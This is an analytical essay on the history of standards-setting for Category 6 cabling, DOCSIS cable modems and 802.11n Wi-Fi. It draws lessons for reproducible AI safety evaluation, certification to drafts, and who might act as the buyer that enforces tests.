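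To find and remove such differences, the committee ran many rounds of interlaboratory tests, called round robins, on numerous manufacturers' products. Members also met in laboratories to check the procedures and the fixtures that held the parts. According to *TIA Approves Category 6* (Beam, 2002), 29 of the finished standard's 71 pages set requirements for systems and components, and the other 42 describe test methods and fixtures that were all new to the industry.

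Neither Shariff nor Beam reports how closely the laboratories agreed in the end. Beam, who worked for the connector maker AMP, expected opinions to vary on how well parts from different makers would work together. Small disagreements persisted in the field. The TIA's list of questions includes one from an installer whose channel failed on one tester and passed on another. The answer was that the two readings might differ by less than the instruments' permitted error.

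### Second priority until March 2001

In Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *Poll indicates TIA approval will boost Cat 6 installations* (2002), Shariff also attributes the delay partly to the TIA treating Category 6 as a "second priority" until March 2001. The TIA first worked on a revision of the whole TIA-568 series, guidance for Category 5 cable already in buildings, and a standard for Category 5e, an improved Category 5. The subcommittee then "went into high gear" on Category 6.

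The 15 months from March 2001 to publication in June 2002 were about a quarter of the total time. Drafting sped up in the final year. The group had moved from Draft 5 to Draft 7 in the two years to June 2001, and it reached Draft 11 a year later.

But a committee that gave Category 6 its full attention from the start would probably have needed more than 15 months, because that was the time taken to finish and ballot a well-advanced draft. By March 2001 the committee already had its channel limits and much of its measurement method. A year earlier, Rybinski had estimated that the most important specification, for near-end crosstalk in plugs, was 95 per cent complete.

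A measurement problem also delayed Category 5e, so Shariff's two explanations overlap. Gigabit Ethernet sends signals in both directions at once on all four pairs, which makes reflected signals a serious source of noise. Di Minico's slides in *TIA-TR42 Liaison* include tests from November 1998 in which moving one patch cord (the short lead between the equipment and the wall) changed the measured reflections by 4 decibels and took them past the limit. The TIA warned the industry that there was no standard yet for checking reflections in installed cable. It put Category 5e on hold in early 1999, and buyers could not get the published text until March 2000.

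Some of this work also helped Category 6. The committee wrote the de-embedding test into Category 5e first, where the limits were looser, so it spent part of the "second priority" years learning to measure. It would have had to do some of that learning even if it had skipped Category 5e.

Commercial rivalry may have added to the delay. Dickman says that every manufacturer wanted its own solution to become the standard. A cable maker interviewed alongside Dickman's article said the committee was debating two different performance specifications. Shariff mentions no such conflict, but a chair congratulating colleagues would probably not have dwelt on it. Category 6 has no equivalent of Simcoe's comparison between IETF standards and other documents, so nobody can say how many months rivalry added.

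### What vendors sold in the meantime

Products described as Category 6 began to appear in early 1998, according to Electrical Contractor, more than four years before the standard. Ballast wrote in Cabling Installation & Maintenance that every cable and connector manufacturer had a Category 6 line by April 2000 (*Categorical confusion*, 2000). Beam thought the industry might have set a record for how long it had sold a product ahead of its standard.

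The companies writing the standard also sold Category 6 products. *PRODUCT UPDATE* (Smith, 2000) lists Siemon and NORDX/CDT among the vendors of Category 6 outlets. Siemon employed Rybinski, who edited the draft, and offered a 20-year warranty on its system. NORDX/CDT employed Paul Kish, who chaired the TIA's parent committee for cabling. Kish warned in 1999 that the "so-called Category 6 connectors" then on sale did not work reliably with other makers' parts.

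Dickman made the sharpest criticism. In November 1999 a well-known independent laboratory verified products as meeting Category 6 channel performance under Draft 5. That draft did not define the ratio between signal loss and crosstalk, the main measure of whether a channel is usable. Dickman wrote that by picking through incomplete drafts, "it's possible for anyone to certify just about anything". Buyers could not easily check such claims, because working drafts stayed within the committee. The public could buy a draft only after the TIA put it to a ballot, and the first ballot on Category 6 came in December 2000.

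Dickman worked for Anixter, voted in standards committees on its behalf, and used the same article to recommend Anixter's Levels as the better guide. Anixter had relaunched the programme in 1997 with new grades above Category 5, which looked more useful the longer Category 6 remained undefined. But the criticism holds up, because Ballast, who worked for the University of Texas and had no cable to sell, found the channel equation for signal loss still missing from Draft 6. Nobody can calculate the ratio without that equation.

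The vendors had a partial defence. ISO had published draft channel limits in 1998, the TIA meant to match them, and they did not change. A customer who bought a complete system from one maker and tested it against those limits took a modest risk. Michael O'Connor of the connector maker Hubbell, who sat on the TIA's connector group, recommended this to anyone willing to pay extra. He was much more doubtful of claims that a single plug or jack complied, because the committee was still tightening the component limits. Until the committee settled them, even the makers of test equipment had to supply different adapters for different vendors' jacks.

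Distributors tried to fill the gap with their own testing schemes. Powell (2000), in *Major distributors tighten up verification programs*, describes how Anixter tested suppliers' products in its own laboratory, while its competitor Graybar paid an outside laboratory, ETL. ETL picked samples at random from Graybar's stock, a stronger check than testing what a manufacturer chooses to send. Both distributors made money from the products they graded. Underwriters Laboratories, an independent testing company, audited Anixter's laboratory in 2000 and later bought its channel-testing business, according to Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *Anixter sells testing and certification process to Underwriters Laboratories*.

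Many buyers waited for the standard. Adriaenssens's employer, Lucent, had predicted in 1998 that over 90 per cent of the market would convert to Category 6 in 2000. One manufacturer, HellermannTyton, put the actual share that year at 10 to 15 per cent, compared with Category 5e. In an online poll just after approval, 37 per cent of respondents said they had been specifying Category 6 all along, and 47 per cent said they would start now. The respondents were self-selected readers of a cabling website, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that formal approval still mattered to customers after four years of advertising. Approval could not guarantee, however, that every cable later sold as Category 6 would comply. The Wi-Fi industry later went further and officially certified products to an unfinished draft.

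### The comparison with AI tests

AI laboratories also have trouble getting the same result from the same test. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes something close to a round robin, which the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran in late 2024. All three tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same set of school mathematics problems. Singapore's score was 89.9 per cent, Britain's 94.8 and America's 96.4. The teams then shared their code, read each other's transcripts, and traced the differences to how their software extracted answers and to limits on the length of the model's output. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 per cent.

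Much larger errors can arise in the same way. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. One benchmark stopped recording a model's output at the first line break. The model Qwen3.6 begins with a passage of reasoning, so the software cut it off before it had answered. Fixing this and related settings raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. Running all ten models through one common set of procedures moved nine of them by at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark.

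Even a single laboratory may be unable to repeat its own result, as with the patch cord that gave a different reading when somebody moved it. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports that 23 runs of one unchanged test of AI agents produced scores from 57.9 to 76.8 per cent. The agents behaved differently each time, and the AI model that graded them wrote new marking criteria for every run.

In all these cases, as with Category 6, agreeing on a target would not have been enough. People also had to compare results and write down details that had seemed too small to matter. AI laboratories have one advantage, since they can copy test software exactly, whereas each cabling laboratory had to build its own reference plug. The three institutes found their discrepancy during a two-month exercise.

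The comparison fails because careful laboratories should converge on a plug's crosstalk, which has a definite value, whereas a model's score depends partly on how hard the tester tries. On a reading-comprehension test, the three institutes deliberately used different instructions and got 73.3, 77.5 and 82.7 per cent. The American team scored highest after spending extra time improving its prompts, and none of the three scores was a mistake. Cable customers use all sorts of plugs, so it made sense for the TIA to test jacks against an agreed range. But somebody trying to misuse an AI model will look for the prompt that works best, so a safety test that standardised on an ordinary prompt could make the model look less capable than it is. A committee would have to specify the tester's effort as well as the software.

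Governments are still working out what to specify. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* on tests of AI agents by participants from eight countries and the European Commission. They say they cared more about understanding problems of method than about the scores, and they had people check the verdicts of two AI judges to see how often they differed.

The cable committee's target also stayed the same, and its channel limits from 1998 were still suitable in 2002. At METR's four-month doubling time, AI capability would grow about 13-fold in just the 15 months of concentrated work at the end of the Category 6 project, so the tasks used in the first round robin might be too easy by the last.

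## Cable modems: a buyers' consortium and an IEEE committee on the same problem

A cable modem connects a home to the internet over its television cable, and two groups tried to standardise it in the mid-1990s. The IEEE's working group 802.14 was open to every manufacturer. A consortium of American cable television companies, Multimedia Cable Network System (MCNS), started a year later and wrote the Data Over Cable Service Interface Specification (DOCSIS). These companies intended to buy the equipment, whereas many of the people who wrote the Category 6 standard worked for companies that sold the cable. The industry adopted DOCSIS, and 802.14 closed without publishing a standard.

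### Two timetables

Sending data to homes over a cable network is fairly easy because one transmitter at the cable company's local hub (the headend) serves many receivers. Sending data back is harder because many homes share each channel, and their signals would collide if they all transmitted at once. The headend therefore has to schedule each modem's transmissions. The rules for this scheduling are a media access control (MAC) protocol, and a modem works only with headend equipment that follows the same protocol. Several manufacturers already sold modems that worked well, but each used its own protocol.

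Laubach, who worked for the modem maker Com21, wrote an account of both projects in late 1998. The IEEE group first met in November 1994 and planned to choose a protocol by July 1996. Its charter allowed only one MAC protocol, but it received 17 proposals. NIST, a neutral party, modelled their performance, according to its *Modeling and Performance Evaluation of Hybrid Fiber-Coax Networks*, and the group used the results in its draft. But the members argued over "both solutions and personalities", in Laubach's words, and the draft did not become stable until September 1998. The IEEE's approval process would have taken about another year.

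John Malone, who ran the cable company TCI, prompted the rival project in December 1995, partly because 802.14 was making so little progress. TCI, Time Warner, Comcast and Cox formed MCNS. Two more operators and CableLabs, the cable industry's research consortium, joined the work, and a consulting firm drafted the specification. The operators had promised much of it by April 1996, but few people believed they would meet that date, according to the trade magazine CED (1996). TCI's Stephen Dukes told CED that the hardest part would have a 50 per cent chance of success if they rushed it out in June, and more than 90 per cent if they allowed time for tests on real cable systems.

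The first full draft appeared in December 1996. MCNS's *Radio Frequency Interface Specification* (1997), dated 26 March, was the first version the consortium considered fit for manufacturers to design from.

| | IEEE 802.14 | DOCSIS |
|---|---|---|
| Start | November 1994 | December 1995 |
| Text stable enough to build from | September 1998 (46 months) | March 1997 (15 months) |
| First certified modems | None | March 1999 (39 months) |
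| Outcome | Projects withdrawn, March 2000 | Industry standard |

MCNS wanted several manufacturers to have conforming hardware by the end of 1997, but the first certificates came more than a year later. The consortium spent 15 months writing the specification, and it took another two years for the first products to be certified.

### Buyers with no design of their own

MCNS published its selection criteria in order of importance. A technology first had to meet basic needs, at a suitable cost, for three to five years. The remaining criteria were freedom from patent royalties, evidence that somebody had already built and tested the technology, room for later upgrades and, last, superior performance. The operators adapted the MAC protocol from a modem that LANcity already sold so that it could carry more data towards the home than away from it. For the signal towards the home, they largely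 reused an existing digital video standard.

The IEEE group chose a more ambitious design based on ATM, which cuts all data into 53-byte cells. Small cells make it easier to guarantee capacity for telephone calls and video while other people download files.

The groups also differed in who decided. Participants vote in an IEEE working group, and those in 802.14 included modem makers such as Com21 and Digital. At MCNS the manufacturers could comment on drafts and offer technology, but the operators decided. The operators had no modem technology to sell, so they lacked the private stake that slows committees in Simcoe's model. They could pick one design and leave the losing manufacturers to adapt. Like Anixter, the distributor that graded network cable for its own purchasing, they didn't need sellers to agree.

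Dukes told CED that every cable company would put the specification into its requests for bids, and "if someone doesn't adhere to that, we're not buying product from them." Modems already in use could stay. An undated student-style paper on a University of Pittsburgh website puts the four founders' share of the American cable market at about 80 per cent. It gives no source, and the figure may describe a wider group of operators, but manufacturers plainly needed these customers.

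By March 1999 the IEEE 802.14 working group wanted to turn DOCSIS, the industry's de facto standard, into a formal one. It voted 25 to none, with four abstentions, to ask CableLabs to submit the next version, and Nikolich and Russell (1999) made the request in *Adoption of DOCSIS 1.1 by IEEE 802.14*. The plan failed, and in November Carlo (1999), in *IEEE 802.14*, told the chair of the DOCSIS certification board that the group saw no development work left to do. IEEE 802's *Agenda & Minutes (Unconfirmed)* (2000) records the withdrawal of the group's two projects the following March, after working-group votes of 48–0 and 42–0. A ballot to disband the group ran until September 2000, according to Nikolich (2000).

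David Fellows, who received Carlo's letter, worked for the cable operator MediaOne. He also chaired the data standards subcommittee of the Society of Cable Telecommunications Engineers, which had adopted DOCSIS as the North American standard in July 1997. A buyer's employee therefore led both the committee responsible for the formal standard and the board that decided which modems met it.

### What the first version left out

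DOCSIS 1.0 treated all traffic alike and sent it in packets of varying length, which suited web browsing but not telephone calls. On the slowest upstream channel, at 320 kilobits a second, a full-sized Ethernet packet of 1,500 bytes takes 37.5 milliseconds to send, compared with 1.3 milliseconds for a 53-byte ATM cell. A voice packet waiting behind an upload could therefore be delayed long enough to disturb a conversation. The usual remedy is to split long packets, but the operators removed that feature from the December 1996 draft to save time.

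Comcast's Steve Craddock, who sat on the certification board, acknowledged the compromise in EE World's *getting a handle on interoperability*. He said the operators had to "freeze the requirements" to begin certification, and that guaranteed quality of service would be a challenge for the next version. Some engineers had hoped to add guaranteed service in software before the first modems went on sale, according to Next TV's *MCNS MODEMS COULD INCLUDE TELEPHONY, OTHER SERVICES*. It instead arrived with DOCSIS 1.1, which CableLabs released in spring 1999.

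That was about 40 months after the operators had started work, compared with the 46 months 802.14 took to reach a stable draft with similar abilities. The consortium was much faster to a basic specification but only slightly faster to one that could handle voice properly. It also started later, so it could learn from LANcity's product and the IEEE group's arguments. Most of its lead therefore seems to have come from publishing a limited version first. This was still valuable, because operators could sell internet access while the engineers worked on the rest.

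Certifying modems for DOCSIS 1.1, the more complex version, was slow too. The first test round began on 30 October 2000, according to Next TV's *Vendors Take Challenge Of DOCSIS 1.1 Testing*, and no modem passed until September 2001.

### Certification in waves

MCNS published the specification before anyone knew how to test a modem against it. Manufacturers complained bitterly about this to CableLabs at a meeting in 1997. Bob Cruickshank of CableLabs told EE World that waiting for a test plan would have delayed the specification by another couple of years, and that a competing technology could have taken the market in that time.

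CableLabs instead had the manufacturers help write the tests. The manufacturers sent engineers and prototypes to its laboratory in Colorado, where they connected their equipment to their competitors'. A one-page set of rules barred anyone from touching another company's equipment without permission. If two products failed to work together, both makers had to report the problem to CableLabs, but nobody else was told. These rules encouraged companies to bring unfinished products and kept early failures from the public.

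CableLabs ran formal certification in scheduled rounds called waves, which each lasted four weeks in 1999. Manufacturers submitted modems by a deadline, CableLabs tested them with headend equipment, and the certification board made the final decision. A company that failed could reenter in the next wave. By 2001 each application cost $95,000, according to Next TV's *CableLabs Starts Wave 19, Advances CableHome Spec*.

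Most entrants failed at first. The counts below come from Next TV's *DOCSIS*, *CableLabs Delays Next DOCSIS-Testing Wave*, *3Com Is the Only Winner In Latest DOCSIS Round* and *Five More Vendors Get DOCSIS Nods*.

| Wave | Companies certified | Companies failed |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth, November 1998 | 0 | More than 12 |
| Seventh, March 1999 | 2 | 7 |
| Eighth, April 1999 | 1, later corrected to 3 | 10, later corrected to 8 |
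| Next, mid-1999 | 5 | 3 |

Across the three 1999 waves, 18 of 28 attempts failed. All eight companies that failed the eighth wave entered the next one, and five of them passed, which suggests that many of the faults were fixable in a few weeks.

CableLabs' own testing caused some of the failures. In the eighth wave, modems from General Instrument and Arris failed because of a software fault in the headend equipment used to test them, according to Next TV's *GI, Arris Get Certified In a DOCSIS Reversal*. The headend, made by Cisco, was the only one CableLabs had qualified at the time. Staff became suspicious when modems from several companies showed the same problem. Cisco corrected the software, and the board certified both modems about two weeks after the original results. An unnamed executive at one manufacturer said the episode raised doubts about CableLabs' processes. CableLabs' president,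 Richard Green, replied that the tests were meant to find such faults. Both had a point, since CableLabs found the fault quickly but had already announced the wrong results.

Next TV reported that the operators were buying uncertified modems after testing them themselves, assuming that a software update could fix any remaining problem. General Instrument's John Burke said certification mattered more for retail sales than for sales to operators. Samsung, however, said that large operators liked its modem but had held off buying it until it was certified. The operators thus used their purchasing power to enforce the specification more consistently than the certificate.

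Within three years of the first certificates, CableLabs had certified 202 models of DOCSIS 1.0 modem, and the operators had the competition between suppliers that they wanted. Next TV's *DOCSIS Paves the Road for Cable's Future* reports that 73 companies had an approved modem or headend.

### Who bore the costs

Small companies with original technology lost the most. CableLabs set up a pool in which manufacturers licensed their DOCSIS patents to one another without royalties. 3Com, Bay Networks, Broadcom and General Instrument joined first, and all four had helped draft parts of the specification. Terayon and Hybrid Networks resisted because their patents were their main asset, according to Next TV's *CableLabs Puts Final Touch On Cable-Modem-Patent Pool*. Michael Harris, an analyst, pointed out that start-ups needed something to set them apart from larger rivals and would lose it by putting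 their key technology in the pool.

Subscribers had no vote either. MCNS put its drafts on a public website, which the TIA did not do for Category 6, but the operators decided which comments to accept. Operators and subscribers both gained from cheap modems that worked anywhere. On other matters, such as upload speed, subscribers depended on the operators' judgement of what customers would pay for.

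The operators could agree because they wanted much the same thing. They mostly served different areas, so a better modem for one did little harm to another. They also shared a rival in the telephone companies, which were preparing their own high-speed service. A buyers' group whose members competed for the same customers would have found it harder to settle on one design.

### Who could be the buyer for AI evaluation

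A bank or hospital that buys an AI system has good reason to test for mistakes that would cost it money, but much less reason to pay for a test of whether the model could help a stranger build a weapon, because that harm would fall mainly on other people. A cable company, by contrast, had to deal with the complaints itself if a modem failed.

Governments are the most plausible buyers for safety evaluation, since they buy AI and answer for harm to the public. The joint tests by the international network of AI safety institutes resemble the CableLabs laboratory in some ways, but no contract depended on the scores. In an executive order of July 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to buy only language models that met principles of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The order shows that a government will write conditions on a model's behaviour into its contracts, but it did not require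 tests for dangerous capabilities.

A government that did require them could still repeat the mistake of the American OSI mandate, which required agencies to buy products built to a standard that few suppliers had made work. MCNS instead started from a modem already on sale. For AI, a government could similarly require an evaluation that laboratories already run and improve it in later versions. Even then, the cable companies' pace would be too slow for fixed test content. If AI capability doubled every four months, it would grow more than 800-fold in 39 months, the time it took for the first cable modem to pass.

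Insurers could charge more to cover an untested system, or refuse to cover it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, launched in 2025 to combine insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard. This is close to the buyer's role, though on a small scale. Insurance works better for frequent, moderate losses than for catastrophes, because insurers have no past claims to use in pricing a catastrophe. A policy also has a maximum payout, so the insurer has little financial interest in harm beyond that limit.

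Large corporate customers could jointly demand evaluations, as the cable companies did, but many of them compete with one another. A company that refuses an untested model may lose business to a rival that accepts it. Without a buyer willing to refuse, evaluators depend on what developers agree to disclose, as in METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic.

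## 802.11n Wi-Fi: a divided committee and certification to a draft

The cable operators could end an argument between modem makers because they were going to buy the modems. Wi-Fi, the trade name for wireless networks built to the IEEE's 802.11 standards, had no such buyer. 802.11n was a new version meant to raise speeds from 54 megabits a second to as much as 600, and the chipmakers that would sell it did much of the design work. They split into two camps, and neither could win the votes it needed. The task group started in September 2003, and the IEEE approved the standard in September 2009. By then, shops had been selling 802.11n products certified to a draft for two years.

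### Two similar designs

Indoors, a radio signal bounces off walls and furniture, so several overlapping copies of it reach the receiver. 802.11n exploits this with MIMO (multiple input, multiple output). The transmitter sends different streams of data from several antennas at once, and the receiver uses its own antennas to separate them. Two streams carry twice as much data as one. Cox (2005), in *802.11n update*, described MIMO as central to both leading proposals.

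The task group received 32 proposals in 2004, only four of them complete (IEEE, 2009). By March 2005 two were left. Intel, Atheros, Agere and Qualcomm backed TGn Sync. Broadcom, Texas Instruments and Conexant backed WWiSE (World-Wide Spectrum Efficiency), and Motorola and Nokia had just joined them. Both designs used MIMO, offered optional 40 MHz channels (double the usual 20 MHz), and saved time by packing several packets into one transmission.

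*Minutes of High Throughput Task Group .11n Session* (Hillman, 2005) records the differences that remained at the March meeting. The main one concerned antennas. TGn Sync wanted beamforming, in which the transmitter measures the path to the receiver and adjusts the signals from its antennas so that they reinforce one another on arrival. WWiSE preferred space-time block coding, which sends the same data from several antennas in different arrangements and does not require measuring the path. Space-time block coding helps an access point with several antennas reach a handset that has only one.

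The camps also combined packets differently. TGn Sync put a marker with its own error check before each packet, so that a receiver could skip a damaged one. WWiSE put a new header before each packet, so that the data rate could change partway through a transmission. TGn Sync's transmissions began with a longer training signal, which wastes time when the packets are short, as in phone calls. TGn Sync also used four reference tones, while WWiSE used two.

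WWiSE's presenter counted nine open differences but conceded that there had been "much convergence". Each camp also said its proposal would lead to a standard sooner, WWiSE because its design was simpler and TGn Sync because its text was more complete.

An engineer with nothing to sell could probably have accepted either design, but a chipmaker stood to gain months of sales if the standard matched the chip it was already developing. Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, quote a participant from a business-school case on Atheros, who asked why anyone would endorse a rival's finished product and "give you a time-to-market lead".

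### Two failed votes and a deal outside the committee

Under the task group's rules, members eliminated proposals one at a time until one remained. That proposal then needed 75 per cent in a confirmation vote. If it failed twice, the last three proposals were reinstated and elimination started again, so a little over a quarter of the voters could keep the group repeating this process. Companies could gain votes by sending more employees, a tactic that later caused a crisis in another IEEE group, 802.20.

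In March 2005 the TGn Sync group's proposal beat its rival, WWiSE, by 178 votes to 153. It then received 182 votes to 140 in the confirmation vote, or 56.5 per cent, short of the 75 per cent required. The group spent the next two months answering 381 comments, shortened the training signal and made several features optional. At the May meeting, after a straw poll, it also agreed to add WWiSE's block coding. According to Hillman, the second confirmation vote was 96 for and 98 against, or 49.5 per cent in favour.

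Only 194 people voted in Cairns, Australia, in May, compared with 322 in Atlanta in March. A Broadcom marketing director told eWeek that the drop in support might therefore mean little. But if the dispute had been mainly technical, a proposal that had moved so far towards its opponents' position should have come closer to 75 per cent.

By then the camps were fighting over procedure. TGn Sync complained that WWiSE had refused repeated requests to meet, and warned that a second defeat would delay the standard by six to eight months. Before the vote, its spokesman, Jon Rosdahl of Samsung, tried to adjourn the meeting for the week. The chair ruled this out of order, but the members overruled the chair by 74 to 64. The roll call on adjourning ran into the next day, and the motion failed.

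In July the three remaining camps, one of which was Motorola and Mitsubishi with a smaller proposal, agreed to write a merged text. In October, 27 companies announced the Enhanced Wireless Consortium, which had its own specification. Intel and Broadcom, which came from opposite camps, had started the consortium. Marvell's *Wireless Industry Leaders Promote Next-Generation Wi-Fi Technology to Accelerate IEEE Standards Development* (2005) presented it as a way to speed up the IEEE's work. Network Computing's *Wireless Propagator* was more critical, noting that firms in the consortium had publicly committed to the IEEE merger only three months earlier.

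The consortium combined parts of both designs, negotiated with the companies that had not joined, and took the result to the IEEE for approval. The task group confirmed it unanimously in January 2006. Within about three months of announcing the consortium, the chipmakers had privately settled a choice that had occupied the committee since 2004.

### Consensus as a war of attrition

Farrell and Simcoe model this kind of deadlock as a war of attrition, a contest in which continuing hurts both sides and the first to give up loses. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the delay arises.

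Suppose two equally strong camps know everything about each other. A camp gets *W* if its own design becomes the standard and *L* if the other one does. Delay costs each camp *c* a month, and no compromise is possible. A camp that gives up now gets *L*. If it holds out for another month, it pays *c* and gains *W* − *L* if the rival gives up in that month. In equilibrium the cost and the expected gain must balance, because otherwise both camps would give up at once or neither ever would. If *p* is the monthly rate at which each camp gives up, then

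*p*(*W* − *L*) = *c*, so *p* = *c*/(*W* − *L*).

Since either camp can end the contest, it ends at the rate 2*p*, and the expected delay is

1/(2*p*) = (*W* − *L*)/2*c*.

With *W* = 100, *L* = 60 and *c* = 2, each camp has about a 5 per cent chance of giving up in any month, and the expected delay is 10 months. Raising the loser's payoff, *L*, to 80 cuts the expected delay to five months, as would doubling the cost of delay, *c*.

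In this version, neither camp gains from the delay. Each has an even chance of getting 100 or 60, an average of 80, but expects to lose 20 by waiting. That leaves 60, the same as if it had given up on the first day. If the camps had tossed a coin at the start, each could have expected 80.

Farrell and Simcoe's own model is more favourable to committees because it gives the delay a purpose. Each sponsor knows the quality of its own proposal but not of its rival's. *W* and *L* are now what the winner and loser receive for each unit of the chosen proposal's quality. A sponsor with a better proposal has more to gain from winning and holds out longer, so the better proposal wins. The time this takes increases with vested interest, which they define as

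*v* = (*W* − *L*)/*L*.

If *v* is zero, the better proposal wins immediately, but if *v* is high, the committee can take a long time to find out which of two good proposals is slightly better.

They then add a neutral participant who cannot judge quality but can stop the contest and choose at random. The neutral participant should let the contest continue only while the average quality of the sponsors that would still hold out is more than 1 + *v* times the quality of a sponsor that would give up next. With the numbers above, *v* is two-thirds, so the proposals of those holding out would have to be at least 67 per cent better on average. Two Wi-Fi designs with the same foundations are unlikely to have differed by that much, so a coin toss in early 2005 might have served everyone well.

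A committee is unlikely to toss a coin openly, and Farrell and Simcoe warn that a formal rule to do so could encourage weak proposals. But they suggest that neutral voters could break a deadlock, as could a government with a deadline or a customer large enough to bypass the committee, like the cable operators.

The real deadlock also lasted 10 months, from the first failed confirmation vote to the unanimous one, but the match is a coincidence because the example's numbers are invented. The ending does not fit the model, because neither camp gave up. Simcoe's model of the IETF, which allows concessions, describes it better. The consortium raised *L* in the formula, since no chipmaker had to start again from a rival's design.

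Farrell and Simcoe assume that both sides would rather have either standard than none. A company that prefers no standard loses nothing by waiting (its *c* is zero or less), so it has no reason ever to give up. An AI developer could easily be in this position if the proposed standard is a safety test that its models might fail.

### What the compromise cost

To raise its support from a majority to 75 per cent, the consortium had accepted other companies' favourite features as options. TGn Sync had proposed one form of beamforming and WWiSE had specified none. The joint proposal had two forms, plus a method for choosing between antennas. Each option added text that reviewers could object to.

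The votes below come from Hillman's minutes and from the records of IEEE.

| Date | Text | For | Against | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2005 | TGn Sync proposal | 182 | 140 | 56.5% |
| May 2005 | TGn Sync proposal, revised | 96 | 98 | 49.5% |
| January 2006 | Joint proposal | All | None | 100% |
| April 2006 | Draft 1.0 | 149 | 171 | 46.6% |
| March 2007 | Draft 2.0 | 231 | 46 | 83.4% |
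| September 2008 | Draft 7.0 | 276 | 17 | 94% |
| January 2009 | Draft 7.0, wider IEEE ballot | 158 | 45 | 77.8% |

The January 2006 vote only chose a starting point. In April, a majority of members voting yes or no decided that Draft 1.0 was not good enough for the next stage. Members submitted about 12,000 comments, compared with about 2,000 for a typical draft, according to Fierce Network. Many were duplicates or corrections to the wording, Griffith (2006) reported in *802.11n*, so the total exaggerates the disagreement. About 6,000 were distinct.

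The group divided the comments among eight teams and took 10 months to prepare Draft 2.0. Failed ballots were normal for Wi-Fi standards. IEEE records show that drafts of 802.11e, 802.11g and 802.11i all failed in 2002, with between 44 and 49 per cent of the vote. Those groups needed six to eight months to pass a revised draft, so the extra features and the quarrel delayed 802.11n by perhaps two to four months at this stage.

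After Draft 2.0 the group needed another 30 months, although Stephens, Li and Kraemer (2008) described the changes as "relatively modest" in *P802.11n Working Group Letter Ballot Report*. Most of the remaining work concerned the optional features. One AT&T voter, Bill Marshall, had almost 1,400 objections outstanding by the summer of 2008. He wanted older Wi-Fi devices to be allowed to use some of the new features. In September the group opened one of those features, a power-saving scheme, to older devices, and Marshall voted yes.

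Other objections were harder to satisfy. The Australian research agency CSIRO held a patent that some members thought essential to the standard, but had not given the IEEE the usual promise to license it on reasonable terms. The task group could only refer the matter to the IEEE's patent committee, which told it to carry on.

The group's forecasts kept slipping. In March 2005 it expected approval in December 2006, and in April 2006 it expected September 2007. By July 2008 it had moved publication to November 2009.

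### Certifying products to Draft 2.0

Broadcom and Atheros were already selling chips based on Draft 1.0 when the committee voted it down, apparently believing that software could fix whatever changed, according to LinuxDevices' *First draft of 802.11n spec voted down* (2006). RCR Wireless' *11n standard falls far short of approval* reports that the chief executive of Airgo, a competitor, argued that the vote proved the draft unstable, while Atheros replied that it had expected the result and foresaw no radical changes. Both companies were defending their own product plans. Buyers had reason to side with Airgo, since early products from different brands often did not work together at the new speeds, and some got poor reviews.

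The Wi-Fi Alliance, the industry association that tests Wi-Fi products and licenses the Wi-Fi logo, normally certified products against finished standards. But 802.11n was years late and incompatible products were already on sale, so the Alliance decided to certify against Draft 2.0. Testing began in June 2007, three months after the draft passed its ballot and more than two years before the final standard. By September 2009 the Alliance had certified roughly 700 products, according to the trade magazine TWICE.

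When the IEEE approved the standard, the Alliance let all these products carry the basic logo for the final version without a new test. It could do this because it had kept its Draft 2.0 requirements as the core of the new programme. Tech Monitor reported that everything the Alliance added was optional, including tests for a third data stream and for the block coding WWiSE had wanted. Internet News' *Wi-Fi Certified 802.11n* estimated that 90 per cent of the laptops bought in the previous year contained draft equipment, so changing the core would have been very expensive.

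Higgins objected in *Wi-Fi Alliance 802.11n Certification Change Complicates Consumer Choices* that the logo could now appear both on old products and on new ones that had passed additional tests. The Alliance responded with labels for the optional features. The labels showed careful buyers what they were getting but made the logo harder to understand.

Certifying to a draft worked here for reasons that would not hold everywhere. Before testing began, members had worked through thousands of comments on the previous draft, and Draft 2.0 had passed a ballot with 83 per cent approval. The Alliance tested only a subset of the draft, leaving out many of the disputed options. It connected each product to equipment from several other makers, so it did not have to rely on the text being clear. Certified products also had to work with at least one older version of Wi-Fi, so if two of them failed to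 connect at the new speeds, they could usually still connect at a slower one. The tests covered only whether products worked together, which is easier to certify than security. Products that the Alliance had certified as secure turned out to share a flawed protocol.

The certificates also helped keep the draft stable. Many of the people voting on later drafts worked for companies that sold certified products, and any change to the core would have cost those companies money. This stability protected buyers, but the same incentive would have made a mistake in the core harder to fix.

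The dispute over Bluetooth shows the risk of certifying products to a draft. Wi-Fi and Bluetooth share a band 80 MHz wide, and a double-width 802.11n channel takes up half of it. In 2008 four voters asked the group to ban such channels from the band, citing the 1.5 billion Bluetooth devices already in use. Stephens and colleagues report that tests found little or no harm to voice calls, but one set found significant damage to Bluetooth music streaming. The group kept the wide channels. It pointed to a signal that devices could use to request narrow ones, and added a recommendation to avoid wide channels when other equipment was known to be nearby. By then almost every 802.11n product on the market had a wide-channel mode. The group might have made the same choice without those products, but Bluetooth users had no comparable influence on the decision.

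For AI evaluation, a draft measurement procedure could meet some of these conditions. Laboratories could try it on several models, settle the core first and make later additions optional. Rerunning a corrected test would also cost far less than replacing hardware. But a model that wrongly passes a test for dangerous capabilities has no slower, safer mode to fall back on. It would be safer to treat a draft certificate as grounds for further testing than as permission to release a model.

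### The ultrawideband group that disbanded

Another IEEE group, 802.15.3a, was working at the same time on ultrawideband, a radio technique that sends data quickly over a few metres by spreading a weak signal across a very wide range of frequencies. It also split into two camps, and after years of fighting it disbanded in January 2006 without a standard. Farrell and Simcoe cite a 19 January news report of its end as an example of vested interest. Marvell's *IEEE Confirms 802.11n Wi-Fi Draft Specification Developed by the Enhanced Wireless Consortium* (2006) announced the 802.11n compromise the same day.

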